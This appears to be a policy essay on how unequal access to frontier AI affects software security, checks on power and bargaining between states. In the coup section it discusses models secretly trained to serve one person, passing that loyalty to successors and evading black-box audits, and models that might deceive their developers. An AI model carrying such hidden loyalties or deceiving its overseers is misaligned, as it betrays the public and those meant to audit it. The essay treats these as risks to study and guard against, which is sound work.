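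The program also affected people who never received the model. Large software makers pay outside researchers to report flaws, and those who specialized in the Glasswing firms' products now had to compete with the firms' own AI-assisted teams. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers, each credited with finding at least one flaw in 2024, and compared them by how much of their work that year had been on the Glasswing firms' code.

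A researcher who had worked only on Glasswing code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch than one who had not worked on it at all, and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese firms' products. Such researchers were as likely as before to report a flaw in a given month, so they did not give up the work. Both estimates are uncertain. The fall could be from 7% to 80%, and the rise elsewhere from 12% to more than fivefold. These researchers' reports on Glasswing code may also have been declining before the launch, since the monthly figures drift downward during 2025.

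This spillover could help organizations that did not receive the model, because experienced people are now looking at their software, but the help seems modest. For the 981 researchers who had done more than half of their work on Glasswing code, the fall amounts to about one fewer flaw per researcher every two years. By a rough calculation, their additional work elsewhere uncovers fewer than 30 flaws a month, in products where people were already publishing over 3,000 a month. Less specialized researchers may have contributed more.

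The benefit is also unlikely to reach the organizations that need it most. Researchers who make their living from bug bounties will presumably move to companies that pay bounties, such as other large software makers, before they examine a small vendor's hospital records system.

Excluded Chinese firms may have gained some attention too. The number of their published flaws credited to independent researchers rose from 113 a month to 142, but it had been rising since early 2025. Mosk also estimates a large increase among researchers who used to work on Glasswing code, but this estimate is based on very few people. More attention can also put users at risk, because a researcher outside China can publish a flaw in a Chinese product through an independent organization without the maker's cooperation. If the maker doesn't repair it, attackers learn of a flaw that users cannot fix.

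Mosk concludes that the restricted release widened a gap in software security between countries. Chinese firms' published flaws rose from 157 a month to 193, but the Glasswing firms' disclosures grew much faster. It is harder to know whether the gap in security widened as much as the gap in disclosures, because nobody can count the flaws that remain in either group's products.

### Users in poorer countries

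People in poorer countries also use Windows, Android phones and Cisco network equipment, so they can install the Glasswing firms' fixes without access to Mythos. A Chinese company that uses Windows can install them too, even though Anthropic bars it from using the model.

Anthropic's scans of open-source software can help poorer states more directly. Anthropic's disclosure page lists a high-severity flaw in DHIS2, an open-source system that health ministries in many low-income countries use to manage patient and disease data. The flaw could let an attacker insert commands into database queries. A single fix by the software's developers can protect every ministry that installs it.

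Mosk's study measures what software makers did. It has no data on whether users install repairs, so it does not show how secure their computers became. The benefit is probably largest for products that update themselves, such as web browsers, and phones that no longer receive updates do not benefit.

The catalogs of attacks may also miss harm to people who don't install patches. They include an attack only if someone notices and reports it, and an organization with no security staff is less likely to do either.

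## What concentrated access does to civil society and checks on power

A clinic without a frontier model still benefits when a software company uses one to fix products the clinic relies on. Courts, legislatures, auditors, journalists and campaign groups are in a worse position, because the institution with the better model may be the one they are supposed to restrain. They have to find out what a powerful government or company is doing, understand it and contest it while it can still be undone. Nobody has measured how much a weaker model hampers that work, so the claim that unequal access weakens these checks rests mostly on argument, plus some evidence about who can use and inspect the strongest systems.

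### How a small group could use AI to seize power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) make the most detailed argument in *AI-Enabled Coups*, published by Forethought. They start from the fact that even dictators have needed other people's cooperation. Soldiers and officials can stop an illegal seizure of power by refusing orders or revealing the plan. If AI systems can do their jobs, a leader no longer needs their cooperation.

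Plots also become easier to keep secret. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each person in a plot has a 5% chance of exposing it, independently of the others. A plot that needs 100 people has less than a 1% chance of staying secret. If AI does most of the work and only five people need to know, the chance rises to 77%.

Davidson and colleagues identify three conditions that would make such a coup more likely. One is that AI systems in the army or civil service obey whoever is at the top. This is the "bad principal problem" again, since a system that faithfully serves its commander won't refuse an illegal order unless someone has designed it to.

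Another risk is secret loyalty. A developer's chief executive, or an engineer with enough access, could train a model to advance one person's interests while appearing to serve everyone. Governments might then adopt the model for sensitive work. If it helps build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them.

Exclusive access to the best AI could give the few people who control it the equivalent of a huge staff of expert planners, hackers and weapons designers when nobody else has anything comparable. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes how a company could gain power without anyone intending it, if a government came to depend on the company's unreleased system for critical operations.

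Davidson and colleagues propose rules against models helping with coups, independent audits for secret loyalties, and buying military AI from several suppliers. They also want developers to share their strongest capabilities with several independent institutions, and they want both the executive and the legislature to build the technical skill to oversee frontier projects. If a president's staff used AI to find a way around an election result, for example, legislators with a similar system would have a better chance of noticing and responding in time.

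### Which steps need a large lead

Sharing capabilities helps counter only the parts of a plot that depend on having a better model than everyone else. The table gives rough judgments about which parts those are.

| Step | Does it need a large lead? | How long would the lead have to last? | What outsiders might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace soldiers and officials with obedient AI | No, the AI only has to be good enough for the job | No lead needed, though the replacement would take years | Purchases, layoffs, new chains of command |
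| Plant a secret loyalty | No, but someone needs access to the training process | No lead needed, but the loyalty has to stay hidden | Very little without inspecting the training data |
| Break into military or government networks | Usually, because defenders with an equal model could find the same flaws | Weeks or months | Perhaps nothing until the attack |
| Outplan political opponents | Yes | Months, for instance through an election or a crisis | Strange events, but not the AI's part in them |
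| Develop and build new weapons | Yes | Probably a year or more, because factories take time | Construction and unusual orders for parts |

Replacing people with AI and planting secret loyalties in models are therefore dangerous even when everyone can use an equally good model. Sharing a model could make a secret loyalty more dangerous if every institution received the same compromised system. Outside auditors may also miss the loyalty. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that auditors rarely detected the loyalty in deliberately disloyal test models when they could only question them, but checks on the training data reliably found the planted examples.

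For the other steps, a plotter needs a lead over rival developers and foreign governments as well as the public. Such leads have been short. Anthropic's lead with Mythos apparently lasted about six months, which is long enough for a break-in but probably too short to build an arsenal.

The value of sharing access also depends on who receives it. In the United States, early government access goes to agencies of the executive branch, the branch best placed to misuse military AI. Giving Congress and the courts their own access would do more to preserve checks on power than giving it to another security agency, though each added recipient increases the risk of theft or misuse.

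### The gap between internal and public models

Developers use their newest models internally for weeks or months before any public release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. Anthropic had Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before announcing it.

In *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe*, Brinton compared the best model that most Anthropic employees could use with the best public one from late February to late September 2026. The employees' model scored about 5 points higher on average on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Mozilla equates an average gap of 8 points on Epoch's own index with about four months, so 5 points is probably a few months. The estimate leaves out any period when only a small team had a model.

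A few months of early access to a model can be valuable. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, wrote in a September post that the Astra model was "probably our biggest competitive advantage" before its general release. He also wrote that his team had moved some of its plans forward by six months (quoted in Liberty 2026, *Living One Model Ahead*).

The gap may since have grown. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies said that the companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees doubted that the companies could release them safely, and some people wanted to keep future frontier models internal permanently. These sources are anonymous and give no measurements, but outsiders have seen some of what the models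 can do. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects the gap between internal and public models to widen by default. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) argues that a public release requires safeguards, legal work and extra training, which slow a company racing to build its next model. The same delay matters more as progress speeds up. If progress doubles in pace, a three-month lead equals six months of progress at the old pace, and if it becomes ten times faster, the same lead equals two and a half years. But a company that withholds its best model loses sales to competitors that release theirs, and it needs revenue to pay for computing power.

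Patel would forbid developers from using a model to build its successor until the public has had access to it for at least 90 days. Brinton goes further and would let developers use only publicly released models for internal research. Both argue that a model too poorly controlled to release to the public should not be used to design the next generation of AI.

This argument is persuasive if the worry is that the model will deceive its developer, but weaker if the worry is misuse, because only vetted staff can use an internal model. Patel partly addresses the misuse concern by allowing the public version to have stronger safeguards and to refuse to help with AI research. Outsiders would then learn roughly how capable the model is, though they still couldn't use everything its developer can.

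### What an outside evaluator could see

An evaluator with access to a developer's records can learn much more than the public can. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, spent eleven weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, interviewed some fifteen employees and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

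METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Anthropic could also redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company did this to avoid helping other developers move faster. That is a sensible motive, but readers can't check whether it justifies each redaction. They do know that redactions took place, because METR had kept the right to disclose them.

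The access revealed information that the public could not have known. In August, Anthropic's published risk report put the acceleration of its research at less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

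A private nonprofit has no legal power to demand this kind of access. Courts and legislatures can compel companies to hand over evidence, but they first have to know what to ask for. Laws on frontier AI differ in whether they cover internal use, and some broadly exempt research.

### What researchers and activists can use

Anthropic and OpenAI offer nonprofits discounts and give some outside researchers free credits. These programs lower the price of models that are mostly publicly available, but they don't let a university study how a developer trained its newest system or what that system does inside the company. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026) argues that top researchers now have to choose between staying independent and working at the frontier, and proposes a publicly and philanthropically funded research commons with its own large-scale computing.

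Open-weight models allow closer study, but many researchers lack the computing power to run a large one, as *Beyond Release* (2025) points out.

Using a closed model can itself be dangerous for activists in authoritarian countries. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, Gladstein (2026) explains that a dissident's questions to ChatGPT or Claude pass through a company's servers, where staff could read them, spies could steal them or a government could request them. Paying usually requires a card from a bank that the company accepts. Anthropic and OpenAI also don't serve Russia or China.

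Gladstein works with the Human Rights Foundation, which has given AI assistants to dozens of prominent activists. The activists have used AI to build apps for prisoners' families and tools for organizing protests more safely. Gladstein recommends running open-weight models locally, but concedes that models small enough to run on a phone are too weak to power the assistants activists need. Renting a larger computer would bring back the risk of someone else reading their questions. A local model also doesn't protect a dissident whose laptop already contains government spyware.

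### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A developer can restrain its government by refusing to supply a model for certain uses. Anthropic tried this in 2026. It had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans," as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports from the court's opinion.

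In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to require AI contracts to permit any lawful use. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and the company refused. In early March he declared Claude a significant supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days.

Anthropic argued that current models were too unreliable to control weapons without human involvement, and that AI made mass surveillance far easier than lawmakers had anticipated when they wrote existing law. The Pentagon mainly argued that it need not depend on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential military operations, as Eastman (2026) reports in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*. There is also a democratic argument for the Pentagon's position, because voters can remove a government but not a company's board.

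Federal courts split over the Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, which were made under different laws. In August a court in California held that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On September 25 an appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

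On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even those that have shown no hostility, and that the Pentagon did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

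Both sides can find support in the argument about coups. A government that punishes suppliers for refusing weakens one of the restraints that Davidson and colleagues want to keep. But Davidson and colleagues also worry about companies that can secretly steer the AI a military relies on, and the judges accepted a milder form of that concern. Buying from several suppliers protects the Pentagon from any one company but also makes each company's refusal less effective, because the Pentagon can turn to another.

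Contract terms are a weak safeguard because a company can change them and the public may never see them. Legislation on autonomous weapons and surveillance would bind every supplier and the Pentagon.

### Whether watchdogs need the strongest model

Public models already serve over a billion people, which is one reason to worry less about concentrated access. A local newspaper can now search thousands of pages of council records in an afternoon, which few could afford to do before. Even an open-weight model a few months behind the frontier is probably good enough for reading budgets, comparing drafts of a bill or preparing a lawsuit.

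Much of a watchdog's power also doesn't depend on AI. Judges can order a company to produce documents, and journalists rely on people who are willing to talk. In the Pentagon case, speed was a bigger problem than analysis, because the original deadline for removing Claude fell on September 2, about three weeks before the appeals court ruled.

A weaker model is a more serious handicap when the other side is actively hiding something, as when an auditor looks for a concealed loyalty or an election office looks for intruders. Legislators also can't use public models to find out what an unreleased one can do. For that, oversight bodies need test results, protection for employees who report problems, and the right to inspect a developer's records. Legislators could secure all of these without giving every campaign group the strongest model.

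Wide access also has risks. *Beyond Release* notes that simple interfaces make models easier for malicious people with few computer skills to use. Someone can generate threats against a reporter, forge a document to discredit a charity or flood a public consultation with comments from invented citizens. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that neither concentrated nor wide access is automatically safe, and that the outcome depends on accountability and on whether people can contest decisions.

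Harassment and forgery mostly don't require a frontier model. People can already do both with public or open-weight systems, so denying auditors and courts a stronger model would do little to prevent either. The risk of misuse better justifies restricting advanced hacking and biology capabilities, which few watchdogs need.

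## How unequal AI help affects bargaining between states

Two states in a dispute usually have a settlement that both would prefer to war, because fighting destroys part of what they are fighting over. If one side would win 80% of the time, both do better when the other side concedes about 80% of what is at stake without fighting. Unequal AI help could keep states from reaching such settlements in three ways. A state with weaker AI might stay away from talks because it expects to lose out in them. It might be unable to check whether the other side keeps its promises. Or it might expect the other side to grow so much stronger that today's promises will soon be worthless.

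Researchers have measured how well AI agents bargain, mostly over small purchases. The arguments about checking promises and about shifts in power rest on theory and history.

### Better and worse negotiators

*Project Deal* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a December 2025 experiment in which AI agents traded Anthropic employees' belongings for them. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each had $100 to spend. Their agents then haggled on the company's messaging system without consulting them. Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest.

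People with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller earned $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in markets where the median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

The people who did worse hardly noticed. Participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on sales or prices.

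Larger studies also find that stronger models bargain better. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), six sizes of one Chinese open-weight model traded with each other, and the larger ones got better deals as both buyers and sellers. However, getting good prices doesn't guarantee reaching agreement. GPT-4o-mini had the highest profit rate in the same study but completed few deals.

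Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, found a similar tension. They had 253 people write instructions for negotiating agents, then ran about 120,000 negotiations between the agents. All the agents used the same model, so only the instructions differed. Agents told to be warm reached agreement more often but got less out of each deal, while dominant agents got more. Instructions mattered more here than in Project Deal, perhaps because people refined them over several rounds instead of answering a ten-minute interview.

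An AI agent's negotiating skill in one setting may not carry over to another. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026), an agent trained only on one-to-one negotiations closed far fewer deals when rival agents competed for the same scarce demand. Models also tend to reach agreement more often with models from their own family, according to *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026). The study's examples come from older models, but if the pattern still holds, an American and a Chinese model might reach agreement less often than two American ones.

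These experiments are weak evidence about treaties. Project Deal's participants were volunteers from one company, trading small items with colleagues. A treaty, unlike a sale, has to last for years while each side is tempted to cheat. Governments can also spend months reviewing a draft, ask allies for advice and refuse to sign. Anthropic adds that Opus may have found better opportunities to trade, in which case the price differences overstate its skill at haggling.

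Even if the results did carry over, they would mostly show that the better negotiator gets better terms. The two sides would still reach an agreement, though it may be an unfair one. Bargaining skill prevents agreement only if the weaker side refuses to negotiate, or later discovers how badly it did and withdraws. A foreign ministry has some reason to worry that it will discover this only later, since Project Deal suggests that terms can seem fair to the side that did worse. It can protect itself fairly easily by taking its time, paying for independent advice and insisting on simple terms.

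### Checking the other side's strength and promises

States also have trouble settling when they disagree about who would win a war. The political scientist James Fearon explained in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why talking does not always resolve the disagreement. A state that wants a better deal has a reason to exaggerate its strength, so its rivals discount what it tells them. It may also have to keep its real advantages secret to preserve them.

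Fearon gives the example of the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while Japan's chief of staff put Japan's odds at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had a far better intelligence service and knew how much its own army had improved. Telling Russia this would not have helped, because the Russians would not have believed a boast, and explaining the war plan would have ruined it. Russia therefore kept refusing to compromise.

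As a hypothetical example, suppose Russia put its chance of winning at 95%, Japan put its own at 50%, and a war would do each side damage worth 10% of the stakes. Russia would then accept no less than 85% of the stakes, and Japan no less than 40%. These demands add up to 125%, so no division could satisfy both.

A state's AI capabilities are easier to hide than its army. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* points out that satellites can help estimate the size of a data center but cannot reveal which algorithms it runs or how capable the resulting models are. Capabilities are even harder to assess when developers keep their best models internal. If the evidence from cybersecurity extends to this case, a state with much better hacking models could presumably learn more about its rival than the rival could learn about it. Japan had a similar advantage over Russia in 1904. The essay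 also warns that better information could backfire, because what a state discovers might alarm it.

Once states have an agreement, each needs to know whether the others are keeping it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains that a state may refuse to limit its own AI development if it cannot trust others to do the same, because it would fall behind if it held back alone. The paper reviews verification methods that include searching for hidden flaws in chips, accounting for the computing done in a data center and protecting whistleblowers. A state with few engineers and weak AI would struggle to use the technical methods.

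An agreement between two states can depend on how well the side that is worse at monitoring can detect violations. Suppose the states agree not to train larger models, and that a state gains as much from cheating unnoticed as it loses if the other side notices. Cheating is worthwhile whenever the other side would notice less than half the time. If the leader in AI would notice 90% of violations and the laggard only 30%, only the leader has reason to cheat. The laggard can foresee this and refuse to sign. A leader that wants the agreement therefore has a selfish reason to help the laggard monitor compliance.

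That help need not involve advanced AI. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, conclude that many of the ideal technical tools do not work yet but that physical inspections can often replace them. For example, an inspector can count the chips in a data center without using a frontier model.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are more pessimistic, arguing in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that inspections would reveal too much. Inspectors at a nuclear power plant learn little about a country's tanks and aircraft, but civilian and military AI are so similar that inspectors who examine an AI system closely enough to rule out military use might learn the country's algorithms, data and military plans. Vaynman and Volpe therefore want states to make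 military AI systems recognizable, for instance with distinct hardware, instead of trying to limit AI itself. Their objection is strongest against rules about how states use AI and weaker against limits on the number of chips in a large data center, which an inspector could check without reading any code.

### Promises from a state that is growing stronger

Even with perfect information, states would still face the commitment problem, in which a side that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its strength later. No world government can force a powerful state to keep its word, and its rivals know in advance that it can demand better terms once it is stronger.

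In Fearon's account, a declining state may go to war because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it does not fear an attack. He argues that the United States fought Iraq over Kuwait in 1991 to stop a single power from gaining great leverage over oil, although Iraq was never going to invade America. In 1914, German leaders worried about Russia's growing army. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans to avoid a war, but nobody could have held it to that promise ten years later.

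The problem is easier to see with numbers, all of them invented. Two states dispute something worth 1 in total. The present period accounts for 0.1 of this value and the future for the other 0.9. A war settles the dispute permanently and costs each side a tenth of the value still at stake, which is 0.1 if they fight now. The laggard has a 0.5 chance of winning today, so fighting now is worth

0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4.

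The leader is about to deploy much better AI, which will cut the laggard's chance of winning to 0.2. To keep the peace, the leader can give up everything in the present period, worth 0.1. Later, it will offer only as much as the laggard could then get by fighting, which is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 of the remaining value. Peace is therefore worth at most

0.1 + 0.9 × (0.2 − 0.1) = 0.19.

The laggard does better by attacking, even though each state would get 0.5 from a permanent even split and only 0.4 from the war. The laggard turns down the split because it expects the leader to break the agreement.

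If the laggard's chance of winning will fall only to 0.45, peace can be worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.35 = 0.415, slightly more than fighting. The break-even point is about 0.43, so under these assumptions war is the better choice if the laggard's chance will fall by more than about seven percentage points.

These figures assume, as Fearon does, that the leader sets all the later terms. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) allows the laggard more, because the leader can credibly promise anything beyond what it could secure by fighting later. If the laggard's chance falls to 0.2, the leader could secure 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 of the remaining value, which leaves 0.3 for the laggard. Peace is then worth up to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37 to the laggard, still less than 0.4.

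| Laggard's later chance of winning | Fighting now | Peace, if the leader sets the later terms | Peace, if the leader gives up all it credibly can |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.415 | 0.595 |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.37 |

If the laggard's chance falls to 0.30, the outcome depends on how much bargaining power it keeps. A laggard that supplies chips or minerals the leader needs may be able to get better terms, in which case it has no reason to attack.

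Powell shows that the same condition explains several kinds of conflict. Peace breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is worth more than what fighting would destroy. In the example, the leader could secure 0.4 by fighting now and 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 by fighting later. The shift is worth 0.23, which is more than the 0.2 that a war now would destroy.

The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. If the laggard's chance of winning a war fell from 0.5 to 0.2 over six periods, by 0.05 in each, the leader could offer the laggard enough to prevent war at every step, even on Fearon's stricter terms. AI could therefore be more dangerous than earlier sources of national power if it changes the balance within a year or two, before states can adjust their agreements.

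Nobody has measured how much an AI lead changes a state's chance of winning a war or its leverage in peacetime. History suggests that leaders seldom start wars only because they fear a rival's growing power. Fearon thinks fear of Russia's growth made Germany more willing to risk war in 1914 but probably did not cause the war by itself.

### Sabotage and refusal to cooperate

A state that is behind in AI has options short of war, such as sabotaging the leader's AI project before it changes the balance of power. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes building deterrence on this threat and calls the result mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under this arrangement, any state that bids for dominance through AI should expect its rivals to disable the project, so it has little reason to try.

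Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly serious actions a state could take against a rival's AI projects. The state would start by spying on AI developers, then secretly corrupt training data or make chips fail more often. It would then move to open cyberattacks on data centers or their power plants, then to physical attacks on them, and finally to a wider conflict. They think the superpowers can already threaten each other in this way, because a large data center is hard to hide and very expensive to protect. They want rivals to agree on what each step means, build data centers far from cities and allow inspections, so that nobody attacks a data center that only runs consumer chatbots.

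The threat of sabotage could ease the commitment problem. A leading state that expects sabotage may do better by limiting its own growth in a way the laggard can see. In Fearon's model, a rising state can gain by giving up some of its new strength if that prevents an attack.

Unequal access to AI makes this kind of deterrence less reliable. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), such deterrence is stable only if each side can see and sabotage what the other is doing. A laggard with poor hacking models may be able to do neither, while the leader can use its models to find and fix the flaws a saboteur would need. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Better computer security, though usually good for almost everyone, could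 therefore leave a frightened laggard with only its most violent options.

Most states could not credibly threaten a superpower's data centers, but they can refuse to cooperate, particularly when cooperating would make the leader stronger. Fearon describes how Finland refused in 1939 to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands that Stalin wanted for the defense of Leningrad. The Finns cared less about the islands than about the further demands they expected Stalin to make once he had them. For similar reasons, a dependent state might refuse to open its networks to a producer state's inspectors, build its government around that state's models or join in export controls. Each step might be harmless by itself but leave the dependent state less able to resist the next demand.

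### How much an AI lead could win

Fearon himself doubts that AI will shift power enough to justify such drastic measures. In a chapter of the Kreps and Brundage collection, he argues that nuclear weapons limit what a state could gain from leading in AI. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with America's, yet its nuclear weapons make an invasion far too dangerous. To remove that protection, an attacker would have to destroy every submarine, mobile launcher and hidden warhead at once, with no chance to rehearse. Even a perfect missile defense would not stop someone from smuggling a bomb into a port.

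On this argument, the laggard's ability to protect its vital interests falls much less than in the example, and a war does far more damage. If the damage to each side is 0.5, the laggard expects to gain nothing from fighting and prefers even a bad peace.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* takes the opposite view, putting the chance above 50% that a country that builds superintelligence alone would gain an advantage nobody could counter. The essay gives little evidence for that figure, and Fearon's points about complexity and the lack of testing are good reasons to doubt it. But Fearon's argument applies only to states that have nuclear weapons or allies willing to use them, and mainly to invasion and threats against vital interests. A nuclear-armed state that lags in AI could still face worse trade terms or lose influence over smaller countries, because it wouldn't threaten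 nuclear war over either.

Mistaken beliefs can cause an attack too. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, emphasizes that leaders act on what they expect AI to do, whether or not they are right. He advises a country in the lead not to exaggerate AI's military potential, but notes that AI companies have strong reasons to exaggerate it when they are raising money. Resilience could also reduce the fear of falling behind. AGI Rideout, a 2026 RAND proposal, recommends that the United States prepare to withstand sudden advances by its rivals instead of relying on winning the race or slowing it down. Other states could do the same, as far as they can afford it.

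### The case that concentration helps

Some people expect agreement to be easier if only a few states and companies have the strongest AI, partly because fewer parties would have to accept it. If each party to a treaty independently has a 90% chance of accepting it (an invented figure), the chance that all of them accept is 73% with three parties and 12% with twenty. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated against the spread of nuclear weapons despite their rivalry.

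Vaynman and Volpe recommend an "AI cartel," a small group of leading states and companies that would set standards for military AI and give others access to the technology only if they follow those standards. They don't think one or two dominant states could do this, because AI capabilities are too widely spread and companies are too important. They also expect the major powers to keep similar AI capabilities, and note that cartels work best when members are evenly matched. Their argument therefore supports concentrating AI capabilities among a few near-equals, but offers little reassurance about one leader far ahead of the rest.

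The cartel would also exclude most states, leaving them subject to rules they did not write. Those rules may work for technology that excluded states can get only from members. They will work less well against a state that can cause serious harm with an open-weight model and does not need the cartel's products.

A clear lead could also make it easier to slow down. A developer that is twelve months ahead can spend six of them on safety and still be first, while one that is a month ahead would fall behind if it did the same. A visible slowdown would also spread the shift in power over more time, which makes it easier to keep the peace through concessions. Fearon notes that in earlier centuries, states that gained territory sometimes let others make compensating gains, which reduced the incentive for a preventive war.

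But a large lead also gives rivals the most to fear. A slowdown will not reassure them if they cannot see it or if the leader can reverse it overnight. Hendrycks and colleagues mention joint off-switches as one way to make restraint more dependable. Mueller discusses deliberately leaving American AI infrastructure open to attack to reassure rivals, but sees large practical and political obstacles, partly because private companies own most of that infrastructure.

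Shared danger makes a promise to slow down more believable. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds risks such as misalignment and misuse to a game-theory model of the race, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation. A leader that fears losing control of its own system has a selfish reason to be careful. The laggard can rely on that reason more than on the leader's goodwill, at least until the leader believes it has solved the control problem.

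Sarah Kreps argues that a faster, more open race could be safer. She worries most about a long period in which nobody knows how capable anyone else's AI is. A faster race could shorten that period, which would help with the information problem in the Russo-Japanese example. But it would make the commitment problem worse, because power would shift before states had time to renegotiate.

AI tools could help both sides, even if one side has better ones. An AI mediator could hear each government's confidential limits and report only whether a deal is possible. If one side would pay up to 60 and the other would accept as little as 40, the mediator could suggest 50 without revealing either number. This works only if both governments tell the mediator the truth. Fearon shows that when a state gives up nothing by making a statement, it will say whatever gets it the best terms, so its rival learns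 nothing. A mediator that only collects such statements can't learn either side's real limits.

AI inspectors could do better because they would examine evidence. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system could analyze code inside a data center and report only whether the facility was complying. The two sides could erase the system afterward, whereas human inspectors would remember what they saw. This could answer much of Vaynman and Volpe's objection that inspections reveal secrets. A laggard would benefit only if it could trust the inspector, which is difficult if the leader built the system. The two sides might use an open-weight model that both had tested, though it could miss violations that a stronger system had hidden.

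Mediators and inspectors cannot force a much stronger state to keep its promises. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* suggests building superintelligent systems that would refuse to help their own governments overpower other countries. A lagging state with proof that the leader's system had this restraint would have much less to fear from the leader's growth, but it would also need to know that the leader could not retrain or replace the system.

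## Whether shared access could win cooperation from excluded states

A state that fears being overpowered might agree not to build dangerous AI if the leading states gave it reliable help from their own systems. Several researchers have proposed this exchange, but no one has tried it, so the best evidence comes from a similar bargain over nuclear technology.

### What each side would supply

*Sharing the AI Windfall*, a 2024 essay, describes the exchange from the American side. The United States could give allies monitored access to frontier models that it keeps from the public, and in return the allies would work to stop weaponized AI from spreading. The United States could also offer money, medical technology, protection in a war, or a say in how developers test new models.

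The leader can make sharing safer by offering a model one to three generations old, slowing it down or restricting it to one field, such as healthcare. But each restriction makes the offer less attractive to states that can download an open-weight model only a few months behind the frontier.

Recipients with more advanced AI industries give up more by cooperating. A country without a frontier developer loses little by promising not to train a dangerous model. It can contribute more by reporting large data centers, stopping chip smuggling and turning away developers who want to escape rules elsewhere. China would have to give up much more. According to the essay, ordinary benefits probably would not persuade it, and the United States might have to share power, for example by giving China some control over the most advanced American models.

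Each side would need to check on the other. If the leader shares computing power through a cloud service, the provider can classify the work that customers run and look for attempts to train a high-risk model, according to *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025). Finding a secret data center would still take inspections or intelligence. The recipient could run the same private test every month to check that the leader isn't quietly supplying a slower or weaker model.

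*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes graduated penalties for recipients that cheat. A first violation would lead to compulsory corrections and closer monitoring. Serious or repeated violations would go to an international enforcement body, and the violator could face export controls and lose access to shared computing power.

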